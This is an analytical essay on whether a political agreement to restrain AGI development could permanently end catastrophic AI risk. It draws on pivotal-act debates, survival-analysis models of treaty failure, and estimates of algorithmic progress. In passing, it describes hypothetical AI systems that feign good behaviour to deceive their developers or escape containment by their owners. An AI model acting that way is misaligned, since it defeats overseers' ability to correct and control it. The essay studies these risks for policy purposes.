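# Can a political agreement end the risk from AGI while the ability to build it remains?

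## Background: the risk period and the proposal to end it by persuasion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all of that work. Developers train an AI model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until it does well on its training tasks. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training compute matters to anyone who wants to limit AI because it requires chips, electricity and money, which an outsider can at least try to measure.

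Some researchers think that a single superintelligence with the wrong goals, built by anyone in any country, would endanger everybody. Training rewards an AI for its behaviour, and many different goals could lead to the same good behaviour during training, including the goal of keeping its influence for later. A developer could therefore end up with a very capable system and not know its goals. If that system were much better than people at planning and research, its owners probably could not contain it, and software can spread across borders. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, rejects much of the pessimists' case but accepts this part. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm somewhere, humanity would have very little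 chance of keeping meaningful control over its future.

Others find the case weak. One critic, replying to MIRI (2024), a strategy statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20 percent, while several people at MIRI seem to put it above 80. The critic objects that MIRI argues by analogy and makes no predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe. This is a reasonable objection to the higher estimate, but it does much less to show that the danger is negligible, and the critic does not claim that it is.

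LessWrong's wiki entry *Acute Risk Period* defines the term as the part of history in which it is possible to destroy all of civilisation, whether by nuclear war or by AGI. Under this definition, no promise could end the period, because it lasts as long as anybody has the means. For AI alone, it is more useful to define the period more narrowly, as the time during which some actor could build an AI that causes an irreversible catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. This leaves open whether a promise could end the period, since a promise might count as reliable prevention.

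MIRI (2017) explained that the risk period has to end before much else can happen, because humanity needs a long stable stretch to work out what kind of future it wants, and people who make irreversible decisions in a hurry will make them badly. MIRI expected that ending the danger from other people's AGIs would take some new technology, and that the quickest way to get it would be for someone to build an AGI with a few concrete engineering tasks and no more ability than those tasks required.

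### What counts as a pivotal act

An action of that kind is a pivotal act, a term that comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practical terms, a pivotal act changes the strategic situation so much that it ends the acute risk period or makes a good outcome far more likely.

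The definition is deliberately strict. Arbital warns that people will want to stretch the term to cover whatever they already work on, by arguing that their project adds a little to something good, such as mathematical knowledge or friendliness between nations, that has some bearing on AI. Curing cancer does not qualify, nor does proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. An AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at ten thousand times normal speed would qualify. At that speed, a century of alignment research would take less than four days, so the copies would no longer be racing anyone, though they might still fail.

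Arbital illustrates the distinction with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for the good ones and black for the catastrophic ones, and most of the deck consists of ordinary cards such as chess programs, trading programs and voice assistants. Researchers keep dealing until an ace turns up. A joker that permanently prevented anyone from drawing an ace would matter enormously, and so would a card that changed the remaining aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red, even though the dealing continued. A card that slowed the dealing by one percent would matter far less, because the same aces would come out a little later.

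Political settlements are hard to classify in this scheme. Arbital lists a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as a borderline case, alongside a gene therapy that would bring everyone up to an IQ of at least 120, but doesn't explain why. Presumably such a government would be a joker if the monitoring lasted permanently and a slower deal if it lapsed. A world government also goes much further than a treaty between states that keep their own armies and data centres.

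Delay raises the same difficulty. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the LessWrong writer Raemon complains that people had begun to use the term for anything that holds AGI back by a few years or decades. One reply fairly objects that delay can be pivotal if it comes with a plan for using the time. A six-year delay is enough if some other project will make the world safe in six years. Otherwise, the delay must be able to last as long as the work takes. According to another reply, the people who talked this way in person had no such plan and seemed surprised to hear that they needed one.

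### Yudkowsky's case against weak acts

Yudkowsky thinks that somebody will have to perform a pivotal act soon after AGI arrives. In a published 2021 debate with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher more hopeful about alignment, he said that in the best case there is a window of three months to two years in which so few actors have AGI that they could all decide not to scale it up to the point of disaster. After that, too many have it for all of them to hold back, so whoever has AGI during the window must use it to stop the rest. His usual example is a swarm of nanomachines that melts all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He does not recommend this, but uses it to convey how much power a pivotal act requires. He says it would be easier to align an AI to perform the act he has in mind, but that this act is just as far outside what politicians are willing to discuss.

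Ngo suggested a gentler option, an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than nanotechnology, since an AI that solves alignment must write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo also objected that the pivotal-act framing "builds in doom by default". He has a point, because assuming that only one enormous act can save the world means dismissing every ordinary improvement before examining it.

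In 2022 Yudkowsky went further and argued that no weak act would be enough. He calls an act weak if an AI could perform it while too feeble to hurt anybody, whatever its goals. The act would also have to keep every other developer from destroying the world a year later, and be something that people cannot simply do now without the AI. Yudkowsky says that nothing meets all these conditions and that there is no reason why anything should.

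Yudkowsky's example was a form of persuasion. In a passage that Andrew Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Yudkowsky supposes that someone improves public reasoning by using GPT-4, which was then unreleased, to post scientifically literate arguments about everything on Twitter. He wrote that this "will be cool", but that Facebook's AI laboratory would still destroy the world six months later, and that if somebody managed to stop Facebook, an open-source group would do it six months after that. He asserts this more than he argues for it, because he does not show that better public reasoning could never lead to laws that bind both Facebook and the open-source group. The example does show that he judges an intervention by whether it stops every developer, a standard that would also apply to a more eloquent model than GPT-4.

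### Many institutions in place of one

Critch, also a researcher on AI risk, agrees that no weak act exists but concludes that if no single actor can do the job safely, none should try. He therefore separates the result from who brings it about. A pivotal outcome is a change that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. A pivotal process reaches that outcome through many institutions, each of which does a part.

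He illustrates this with an "AI immune system", in which the internet is far more secure and a worldwide network of devices is ready to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI, using an electromagnetic pulse. It would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed the system on everybody. But if several states and companies designed the devices, installed them in their own territories and secured their own networks, they would be carrying out a pivotal process without any one of them performing a pivotal act.

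Critch's reasons are mostly practical. A laboratory that plans to destroy everyone else's chips frightens its rivals, who then hurry to build AGI first. It also needs staff who are willing to break property law and ignore borders, and its executives have to worry that such people might leave with the technology and use it against the company. Piecemeal change by many institutions causes less alarm. Critch claims only that this approach is safer and more practical than the alternative, not that it will succeed.

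Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking what "way more secure" means, who would run the pulse emitters and how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence would be used against a country that refused. He said nobody could tell whether the proposal was less frightening until Critch made it less vague. Critch is right that it matters who acts, and Yudkowsky's questions don't address that point. But a coalition of states would have to answer them just as a lone laboratory would, because somebody would still have to inspect computers whose owners object.

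Christiano disagrees more fundamentally, because he doubts that anything pivotal needs to happen. He argues that aligned AI systems can reduce the risk in several ways at once, by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and using up the "free energy", the openings that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. A commenter on Raemon's post made a similar point about nuclear power stations, which are safe mainly because engineers build in many layers of defence and only occasionally because firefighters are brave.

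Christiano also thinks that Yudkowsky misjudges the politics. He argues that a laboratory powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could dictate anything else it liked, and that states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He finds ordinary influence on policy more promising. He concedes that a policy change on this scale would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives survival.

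### The proposal to persuade

A hopeful plan would combine Critch's many institutions with Christiano's convincing demonstration. AI could help convince the people who might build a dangerous system, and their governments, not to build it, without needing to overpower them.

In the simplest version of the proposal, AI supplies evidence. Experiments may convince people who are unmoved by arguments, and Christiano thinks researchers can study some of the worst failures in advance, such as an AI that behaves well only to deceive its developers. MIRI supports other groups' demonstrations of early warning signs, but holds that nobody can safely demonstrate the capabilities that worry it most, and that by the time anyone can demonstrate them, it will be too late. This dispute reflects a disagreement about how AI improves. Christiano expects a slightly less impressive version of every alarming ability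 to appear first, which would give researchers something to demonstrate, while Yudkowsky expects sharper jumps.

In a more ambitious version, AI advises the people in charge. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), imagines an increasingly intelligent AGI that carefully explains to its owners what will follow if they let AGI spread. Herd writes that they might or might not accept the argument. In Herd's scenario, the advice pushes them towards seizing control of the world rather than signing a treaty, but an adviser could argue for either.

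The COVID pandemic offers some evidence that advice affects how governments respond to a threat. In the discussion under Christiano's post, one commenter noted that governments' early responses varied widely, and attributed part of the variation to whether leaders, when they panicked, were listening to someone who understood the problem well. A sceptic in the same thread replied that COVID was the easier case because governments had seen similar diseases before, masks and closed borders were much less burdensome than anything that would restrain AI, and a virus does not plan ways to evade countermeasures.

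AI might also mediate between rival powers. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* describes how such powers could fail to reach a peaceful arrangement even when one is possible. Leaders may misread the strategic position and hold out for better terms than they can get, or the only workable terms may be so complicated and unfamiliar that nobody finds them, or learns to trust them, in time. A capable and trusted mediator could plausibly help with both problems. It could do less about another danger the essay describes, that a leader may understand the position and still prefer war because it benefits him.

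Persuasion does not depend on AI, and the people who once had the least faith in it now practise it. MIRI worked mainly on technical research until about 2022 and has since turned to raising the alarm (MIRI, 2025). Its stated aim is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It believes that lawmakers will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they truly understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. In the meantime, it asks governments and laboratories to prepare an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing power that would let them halt dangerous development as soon as they decide to. MIRI wants the ban to last only until people know how to build smarter-than-human systems safely, and would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built them. There are also milder proposals, such as a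 negotiated slowdown between the United States and China, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

Persuasion may not produce an agreement at all. Christiano himself calls "don't build powerful AI" a difficult policy problem, one that needs a kind of cooperation between states that has often failed even when the stakes were just as clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge, and COVID led him to lower that estimate. Suppose, though, that the demonstrations are convincing, the advisers give good advice, the mediators find terms, and every government and company that could build AGI signs a restraint agreement. Such an agreement is a commitment not to build a given kind of AI, made while the signatories remain able to build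 it. What would signing it change, and what would stay the same?

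## What it would mean for an agreement to end the danger

There are three reasons an actor might never build a dangerous AI: it lacks the means (inability), it has the means but somebody else reliably stops it (prevention), or it has the means and nobody would stop it, but it chooses not to (restraint). These look alike from outside, but they differ in what would have to change before a dangerous AI appeared.

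Suppose a country has large data centres, plenty of advanced chips and a few thousand capable engineers, but doesn't want to build AGI. Its government believes the warnings and has signed a restraint agreement. That restraint ends when this government or the next one changes its mind, and the country could then start work on AGI without first having to build a factory or learn anything new.

Now suppose that foreign governments can prevent the country from building AGI because they hold digital keys that its chips need to work. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposals in which the signatories hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its keys. Finke's analysis assumes the less favourable case, in which no such keys exist and states comply mainly to protect their reputations. If inspectors went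 further and shipped the chips abroad, the country would be unable to build AGI, but only until it bought or made more chips, because its engineers would still know how.

Prevention also depends on choices, so it is less distinct from restraint than it seems. The governments that hold the keys have to keep guarding them and be willing to use them, perhaps against an ally. Still, under prevention, a party that decides to build a dangerous AI can do so only if the others fail to stop it, while under restraint its decision is enough.

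Threats fall somewhere between prevention and restraint. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading AI power and a follower six months behind, in which each side pays for monitoring and resumes development if it catches the other cheating. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, cheating stops being worth the risk once monitoring has about a 32 percent chance of catching a secret advance in time. At that rate, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68 percent of the time. The threat of resumed development gives governments a reason to comply, but it does little to stop one that misjudges the odds.

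### The argument against relying on restraint

If the acute risk period lasts until something reliably prevents a catastrophe, then a promise can end it only by being reliable. The argument that promises are not reliable enough has five steps:

1. A restraint agreement changes what the parties choose and leaves their ability to build in place.
2. The cost of building falls as hardware and algorithms improve, so more parties are able to build each year.
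3. Projects below a certain size escape detection.
4. Over a long enough period, some party cheats or leaves.
5. The yearly chance of failure therefore does not shrink towards zero, and restraint alone only postpones the danger.

The agreement fails if somebody builds the forbidden AI, whether by cheating, by withdrawing or by never having signed. A violation that inspectors catch in time does not count as a failure. Failure might not lead to catastrophe, because the AI could turn out to be harmless. If the odds of that are even, the chance of catastrophe is half the chance of failure.

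An older version of the argument concerns nuclear weapons. Hellman, in *Nuclear War*, an essay from the Cold War, compares deterrence to Russian roulette. Someone who swaps a six-chambered revolver for one with 600 chambers can expect to live a hundred times as long, but if he plays every day he has only delayed his death. Hellman thought that halving the arsenals would not change this. Even abolishing them would not, he thought, because people would always know how to build new weapons and a war would put them under tremendous pressure to do so. His remedy was to replace the "mentality of war" with a new way of thinking. People who thought differently would still be able to build the weapons, so Hellman must have believed that some changes of mind are close to permanent. Anyone who hopes for a lasting agreement on AI needs a similar belief.

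The AI case is harder because AI is getting cheaper to build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a long halt that covers both hardware and algorithms. It argues that if an agreement limited only one, AI would keep improving through the other. It concedes that the agreement would fail if another approach to AI succeeded with far less computing power.

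An agreement could also collapse without anyone cheating, because as AGI becomes cheaper to build, even honest parties have a reason to leave. Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that was once far behind but now has enough chips to match the leading signatories. He recommends letting signatories withdraw at four months' notice so that they can stay ahead of such a state. Four months is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. Signatories might be able to leave even without a withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to withdraw after certain fundamental and unforeseen changes of circumstances, and Finke thinks that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories could be such a change.

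### How long an agreement lasts

Survival analysis is the study of how the chance that something has failed grows over time. Toby Ord, a philosopher, gives a plain account of it in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Let h(t) be an agreement's failure rate at time t, meaning the chance per year that it fails now, given that it has not failed already. Divide the future into short steps. The chance of getting through one step is 1 minus the failure rate times the length of the step, and the chance of getting through them all is the product of these numbers. As the steps become shorter, the product approaches

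S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

where S(T) is the chance that the agreement lasts until time T. The integral simply adds up the failure rate over the whole period. Ten years at 10 percent and fifty years at 2 percent both add up to 1, so both leave a chance of exp(−1), or 37 percent.

Three invented cases show why it matters whether the rate stays level, rises or falls. In the steady case, the rate stays at 2 percent a year. In the growing case, it starts at 1 percent and doubles every five years, as it might if falling costs kept adding potential builders. In the fading case, it starts at 2 percent and shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.72) every ten years, as it might if inspectors kept improving.

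| Chance that the agreement still holds | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 50 years | For ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 82% | 67% | 55% | 37% | 0% |
| Growing | 81% | 34% | 1% | almost 0% | 0% |
| Fading | 88% | 84% | 83% | 82% | 82% |

Compounding the steady 2 percent once a year, instead of continuously, gives 36 percent at fifty years. In the growing case, the rates add up to 0.01 × (5/ln 2) × (2^(T/5) − 1), or 0.22 after ten years, 1.08 after twenty and 4.54 after thirty. In the fading case, the sum never exceeds 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, however long the agreement runs, and exp(−0.2) is 82 percent.

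After ten years, the chance of having avoided failure is still similar in all three cases. The signatories would therefore learn very little about which case they were in from a decade without a failure, although one of these agreements will almost certainly have failed twenty years later. The case in which the failure rate grows starts with the lowest rate of the three.

An agreement's average lifetime can also overstate how long a government can rely on it. Ord points out that when the rate of failure is constant, something has an 80 percent chance of surviving for only about a third of its half-life. The steady agreement has a half-life of 35 years, so a government that wants 80 percent confidence can count on it for only 11 years.

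*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models how long a civilisation survives when some number of actors could each release a biological weapon that destroys it. Survival time falls as the ability to build such weapons spreads. If a constant number of actors gives a median survival of 600 years, letting the number grow by 1 percent a year cuts this to about 190. Doubling the number every five years would cut it to about 32. The calculation assumes that new actors are as dangerous as the existing ones. This could be wrong in either direction, since a newcomer could be a cautious small state or a reckless company.

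The failure rate could rise even without newcomers. In Gan's model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A follower that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that keeps to it, but a follower that starts two years later needs only 5.74 months, which leaves the leader less time to notice and respond. This result depends on Gan's assumption that computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the agreement also capped the number of chips, the catch-up time would shrink more slowly.

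### Ending the danger and postponing it

By this formula, an agreement ends the danger only if its failure rate adds up to a small total over all future time. If the total is infinite, the agreement will eventually fail and has only postponed the danger. A finite total gives the agreement some chance of lasting forever, and that chance is high if the total is small. For example, a total of 0.05 means about a 5 percent chance that the agreement ever fails.

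By this criterion, people sometimes overstate the argument against restraint. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, argues that anything with some chance of happening in each period is almost sure to happen eventually. That holds if the chance stays constant, but not if it falls fast enough. In The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), the political scientist Joseph Nye cites a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. Garwin calculated that if the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent this year and falls each year to 80 percent of the previous year's level, the chance for all time is only 5 percent. According to Nye, campaigners for abolition object that even halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero, but a 1 percent risk that halves every year adds up to only 2 percent.

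But an agreement can still be certain to fail eventually even if its failure rate falls towards zero. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) showed in *The Probability of Nuclear War* that if the yearly probability of war shrinks by a constant factor, the eventual probability stays below 1, whatever the starting point. If the yearly probability doesn't shrink, or if the proportion by which it shrinks itself declines at a constant rate, the eventual probability goes to 1. Suppose an agreement's yearly failure rate after t years is 0.02/(1 + t/10), so that it starts at 2 percent, halves after ten years and takes ninety years to reach a tenth of its original level. The agreement would have a 62 percent chance of lasting a century and a 40 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, but it would still fail eventually.

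The fifth step of the argument should therefore be that the yearly chance of failure does not fall fast enough to keep the total chance small. The other four steps make this plausible but don't prove it. Knowing that many parties can build AGI, and that some could do so in secret, doesn't tell us how often any of them will want to. Someone could accept that the ability to build it will spread and still expect the desire to build it to fade faster. Only evidence about how governments behave could show whether that is right.

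Most supporters of an agreement would also not require it to last for ever. A temporary agreement has to last only until its exit, the condition or event after which nobody needs it. People who think certain kinds of AI should never exist, a position Finke mentions, do need an agreement that lasts for ever. Everyone else has to add the risk before the exit to the risk after it.

In Gan's model, how much a pause helps depends heavily on the risk after the exit. Gan assumes that racing at full speed carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, provided that the first country to reach the most advanced stage somehow ends the danger from both, for example through a "defensive intervention". On the same assumption, a two-year mutual pause for safety research lowers the risk to 7 percent. If the second country instead carries on until it also reaches that stage, the same pause leaves the risk at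 79 percent. The numbers are only illustrations, but they show that a pause can look like a near-complete solution when the assumptions about what follows it implicitly include a pivotal act.

### Whether the risk can fall for good

One reply to the argument is that it sets a standard nothing can meet. Inspectors miss things, electronic locks break, and even a world government could fall. If ending the danger requires a failure rate of zero, then even melting all the world's GPUs would not end it, since somebody could make more.

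This is a good reply to anyone who demands zero risk, but the criterion here is only that the total risk be small. Ord makes the same point about human extinction in passages from *The Precipice* that appear in *What is existential security*. At a constant risk of 1 percent a century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be better than 90 percent. Ord concludes that humanity needs a strict "risk budget" for its entire future. A constant risk could also fit within the budget if it were tiny and the future finite. A risk of one in 100 trillion a year adds up to about 1 percent over a trillion years.

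Prevention and restraint can therefore both fail, and the important difference between them is how their failure rates change over time. Prevention may hold up better. Technical progress makes AGI cheaper to build, and pure restraint gives nobody a better way to stop it, whereas under prevention the same progress can also improve the tools for inspecting computers and tracking chips. It is less clear whether progress would help inspectors as much as it helps builders.

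A wider debate concerns whether humanity can ever become safe from its own technology. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", in which a civilisation can destroy itself but has not yet learned to limit what it does. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines the hypothesis that the risk is high now and will soon drop to a very low level. Some philosophers think reducing extinction risk is astronomically valuable, and Thorstad finds that this is true only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. He compares a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend to one who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first has good reason to spend a great deal on surviving until Monday, while the second will almost certainly die whatever she does.

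Thorstad doubts that the usual explanations can produce such a drop. Growing wisdom is the explanation closest to a political agreement. Ord hopes that humanity will become more patient and more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already hold at least 5 percent of the world's population each, so merging countries into a single actor would make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to that actor as it is to one of those countries now. He thinks the drop would have to be far larger than that. Leopold Aschenbrenner offers another explanation, an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when the main source is technology, and that each country would rather leave the cost of global safety to others. He also doesn't expect settlements on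 other planets to protect people from a hostile superintelligence.

These doubts are reasonable for a risk that has to stay very low for thousands of centuries, but an agreement might need to achieve much less. If greater unity cut a 2 percent yearly failure rate by a factor of twenty, to 0.1 percent, the chance of lasting a century would rise from 14 percent to 90 percent. Thorstad's figure is also an upper bound on how much more a united humanity would care about the risk, not on how far the risk would fall. A small increase in concern could reduce the risk a lot if an effective measure were cheap.

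Nye adds that the chance of failure in one year depends on what happened in earlier years. He argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it so likely in 1962. Similarly, if inspectors uncovered a secret project to build the forbidden AI, the discovery might frighten governments into stricter controls. But events can also raise the chance of failure. If one government cheated and gained from it, others would have a reason to follow. Rendall also describes how long periods without an accident make people careless, as they did at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Because each year's chance of failure depends on earlier events, failure is not mathematically certain, but the chance will not necessarily fall.

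Some defenders of the time-of-perils view reply that yearly rates are a poor way to think about AI, since most of the danger comes with a single transition. Gan draws a related distinction between the hazard of continuing to use an AI of a given ability and the hazard of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause stops the second hazard while it lasts. If humanity has to get through the transition only once, the risk could drop for good afterwards. This is a good reason to wait until people know how to build AGI safely. But the drop comes from building it successfully, and an agreement not to build it keeps the world from going through the transition.

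AI might also make institutions more durable, a possibility that Thorstad mentions but sets aside as too large for his paper. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) considers how AGI could preserve an institution's aims, carry them out and protect the institution from disruption. Foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and technological changes that favoured new values have all undone institutions in the past. An agreement that AGI enforced might be safe from all of these. But a restraint agreement forbids anyone to build the AGI that would enforce it, so this kind of durability is available only after someone has built an AGI that the parties can trust.

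### A moratorium that lasts

Some people who believe that the world needs a pivotal act think a moratorium could be one, if a coalition of governments kept it in force for as long as alignment research needed. Governments could maintain it indefinitely if they wanted to, because advanced chips come from a small number of very complicated factories that they could control. A moratorium might also begin weak and grow stronger. The signatories could use limited AI systems to improve computer security and chip tracking, which would make the ban harder to break while people worked on alignment.

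This is a correct reading of the definition, but it makes the whole argument depend on the word "lasts". Nobody disputes that a ban would be enough if it held for as long as necessary, only whether persuading governments to sign one makes it likely to hold. On the day of the signing, people cannot tell a ban that will last a century from one that will last six years. If inspections and control of the chip supply make the ban last, then those measures are the pivotal ones. Persuasion may still be how governments come to adopt them, and Critch would count it as part of a pivotal process.

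The faster building AGI gets cheaper, the stronger the measures would have to be. Suppose that falling costs double the number of potential builders every five years, and that the agreement starts with a 1 percent chance of failing each year. Enforcement would then have to halve the risk from each potential builder every five years just to keep that chance at 1 percent, and the agreement would last a hundred years on average. For the agreement to have an 82 percent chance of lasting forever, enforcement would have to halve the risk from each builder about every 3.7 years for as long as costs kept falling.

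## How fast the cost of building AGI falls

If enforcement has to keep pace with falling costs, it matters how fast they fall and whether they would keep falling under an agreement. An AI of a given ability gets cheaper to build in several ways. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, lets developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Hardware progress makes each operation cheaper, because newer chips do more for their price and use less electricity. Developers can also save work by reusing existing models.

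An invented example shows why an agreement has to treat these savings differently. Suppose that training a dangerous AI takes 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that, so about 8,000 H100s could finish the job in a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power. At the same cost and power per chip, 8,000 chips would cost about $280 million and need 12 megawatts.

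Engineers measure the capacity of different chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip five times as fast as an H100 counts as five. Faster chips therefore reduce the number of chips needed in the example but leave the requirement at 8,000 H100-equivalents, whereas a method that needs half the operations cuts it to 4,000. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. This limit allows fewer chips as they get faster, but it doesn't adjust for better algorithms, which let the same 16 H100-equivalents achieve more every year.

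Hardware improves fairly steadily. Pilz and colleagues report that AI chips get about 1.38 times faster each year at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Chips in the leading supercomputers, which tend to use the best ones, get 1.6 times faster, and these systems also do 1.34 times as much work per watt each year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that performance per dollar grows about 1.3 times a year. After five years at yearly rates of 1.38 for speed, 1.34 for work per watt and 1.3 for performance per dollar, the run in the example would take about 1,600 chips, a little under 3 megawatts and $75 million. It would be much easier to pay for and to hide, although it would still use 8,000 H100-equivalents.

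Reusing an existing model can save far more. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation also makes models cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that better methods cut the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance by a factor of 3.2 a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most such savings to distillation. An agreement that stopped anyone from training stronger models would limit what distillation could achieve, but people could keep making cheaper copies of the models that existed when the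 agreement began.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, E is the error that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. A bigger model or more text lowers the loss. The researchers assumed that each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying N and D by constant factors, and they fitted those factors to the data. Because training takes about 6ND operations, the factors show how much compute a year of progress saves.

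"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. The data would also fit a halving time of about 5 to 14 months. The transformer, a network design from 2017 that underlies nearly all current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 (95 percent confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to almost two years of average progress.

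Later estimates are mostly higher, and they vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2- to 6-fold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses about 6-fold, from later work by Ho. *The Closing Window* (2026), also by Barnett, cites estimates from 3- to 60-fold. Epoch AI's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2- and 50-fold. This guess includes savings from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

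The estimates disagree partly because there is little data. The simplest method is to fit a trend line to models that reach the same score with less and less compute, but there are often only a few such models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well on roughly a fifth of the compute. Compounded over a year, that rate would be a 244-million-fold improvement. Statistical methods such as Ho's use more data but need stronger assumptions, including that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports a critic's calculation that dropping this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

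The higher figures are also hard to reconcile with what developers changed. A tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or only about 2.5-fold a year.

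Better training data probably explains much of the gain. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models with each year's published methods on each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. Better text reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the whole period, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Changing both together reduced it only 1.57-fold a year. They suggest that their figure is much lower than Ho's partly because their runs never exceeded 10¹⁹ FLOP, and some improvements may help only in larger runs.

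### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual inventions behind the trend. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a 22,000-fold reduction in compute in about a decade. Gundlach and colleagues removed the improvements from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the changes they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10. Published estimates for changes they did not test contributed another factor of less than 10, which left most of the 22,000-fold reduction unexplained.

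They found much of the rest by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older design. An LSTM took 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If the gap keeps widening at this rate, the transformer cuts the compute needed 352-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the amount they assume for a notable 2023 model. A better balance between model size and training text, which also matters more in large runs, cuts it another 3.7-fold. With smaller improvements included, the total reduction is about 3,360-fold.

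If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run, and companies make larger runs every year, then the yearly rate of algorithmic progress includes gains that would occur even if nobody invented anything. A developer that cannot enlarge its runs gets none of those gains. For very small runs, Gundlach and colleagues think algorithms may have improved more slowly over the decade than hardware did.

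The result is a long extrapolation from LSTM experiments that, Epoch AI notes, stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the scale to which the researchers apply them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested whether extra compute helped newer models more than it helped those from late 2022 and 2023. The estimates suggested that it did, but none was statistically significant. This does not contradict the LSTM result, because the comparison starts five years after the transformer appeared. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the post-2017 improvements they tested saved about the same proportion of compute at every size, so the largest scale-dependent gain may have been a one-time event.

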